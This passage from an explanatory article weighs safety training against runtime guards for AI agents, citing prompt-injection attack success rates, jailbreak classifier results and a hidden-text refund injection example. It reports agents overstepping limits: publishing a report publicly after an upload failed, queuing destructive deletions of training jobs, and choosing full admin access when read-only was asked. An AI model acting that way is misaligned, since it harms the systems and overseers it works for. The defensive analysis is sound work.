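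Neither approach reliably covers cases that its developers didn't foresee. Meta-SecAlign was trained on generic requests, and its protection carried over to agents that browse the web and call tools. But attackers who used the model's own weights to optimise an attack still succeeded 47.1% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 98.1% against the undefended model. A guard can handle an unforeseen action by applying a general rule, such as blocking whatever the user didn't authorise, but only if the action passes through the guard. Coverage also varies by type of task. In the experiment by Verma and colleagues, checking calls and asking for revisions reduced unsafe file and database calls from 21.5% to 10.5%, but unsafe system administration calls only from 21.5% to 16.5%.

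Both approaches can make an agent less useful. Faulty training can ruin an agent's performance even on tasks that involve no outside text, as happened with SecAlign. A guard mostly does damage when it wrongly blocks a call, and a user may be able to overrule it. The guard in Verma and colleagues' experiment barely affected task completion. A guard can also save work when it replaces manual approval. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more code changes, but those users may already have been more productive.

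A guard is much easier to audit than safety training. It can record each action, the verdict and the rule behind it, and a developer can run a new version on the same recorded calls. An agent that never proposes a dangerous call leaves no comparable record of why. Retraining also changes the calls it makes, so the developer has to repeat whole tasks to find out what has changed. Deliberative alignment gives auditors some written reasoning to read, but that reasoning, like a judge's stated reasons, may not be what produced the decision.

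Safety training also stays with a model when its developer releases the weights, whereas a guard on the developer's servers does not. A guard can be released for download too, but users can leave it off. Later fine-tuning can weaken trained behaviour, even when that isn't the aim. Li and Zhao's models became more likely to comply with some harmful requests after training meant to make them safer. These weaknesses matter less when the protection benefits the person running the model. People who run their own agent want it to resist prompt injections, so they have a reason to keep Meta-SecAlign's added weights. Someone who wants help with a weapon has a reason to remove the safeguards, and neither approach can prevent that once the weights are public.

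### When to rely mainly on each

Safety training deserves most of the effort when an agent reads a lot of untrusted text, works quickly and serves someone who wants it to be safe. Training affects every step, including file edits and messages that a guard may not check, and it still works when users turn the guard off. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The Trajectory Labs result also favours training, because an unguarded Claude model resisted the attacks better than a guarded GPT-5.6 Sol. For a company that doesn't train models, this mostly means choosing a model that resists attacks before spending time on a guard.

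The case for a runtime guard is strongest when safety depends on local facts and permissions. An agent can't learn from general training which server a company trusts or what its returns policy is this month. Anthropic describes three actions by its own agents that auto mode stopped. After an internal upload failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third, told to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. The models behind all three actions had extensive safety training, and each action would have been acceptable in some other setting.

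An agent that only searches the web and summarises what it finds may need no protection beyond a sandbox and a model trained to resist prompt injection. It reads hostile text constantly, but it has few ways to cause damage, and checking every page would slow it down. The main remaining risk is a misleading summary, which a guard on tool calls would not catch.

A coding agent that works unattended for hours needs safety training, runtime checks and a sandbox. It reads files and web pages that may contain prompt injections, and it can delete the wrong thing even without an attacker. Training has to cover the many small decisions inside the project folder, while runtime checks mainly cover actions that reach shared systems or can't be undone.

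Questions about weapons need a separate classifier as well as trained refusals. The subject is narrow, and the rules are the same for every user. Training alone was also not enough in Anthropic's 2025 tests, where the chatbot refused 14% of automated jailbreaks without classifiers and over 95% with them.

The shop's refund agent should rely mostly on coded rules and a guard, because the agent's permissions are specific, the shop's policy changes, and each payment is a clear point for a check. A model that resists injections would still help, since it might ignore the white text and never propose the headphones refund. But the shop shouldn't depend on that when it can check each refund against what the customer selected on its website.
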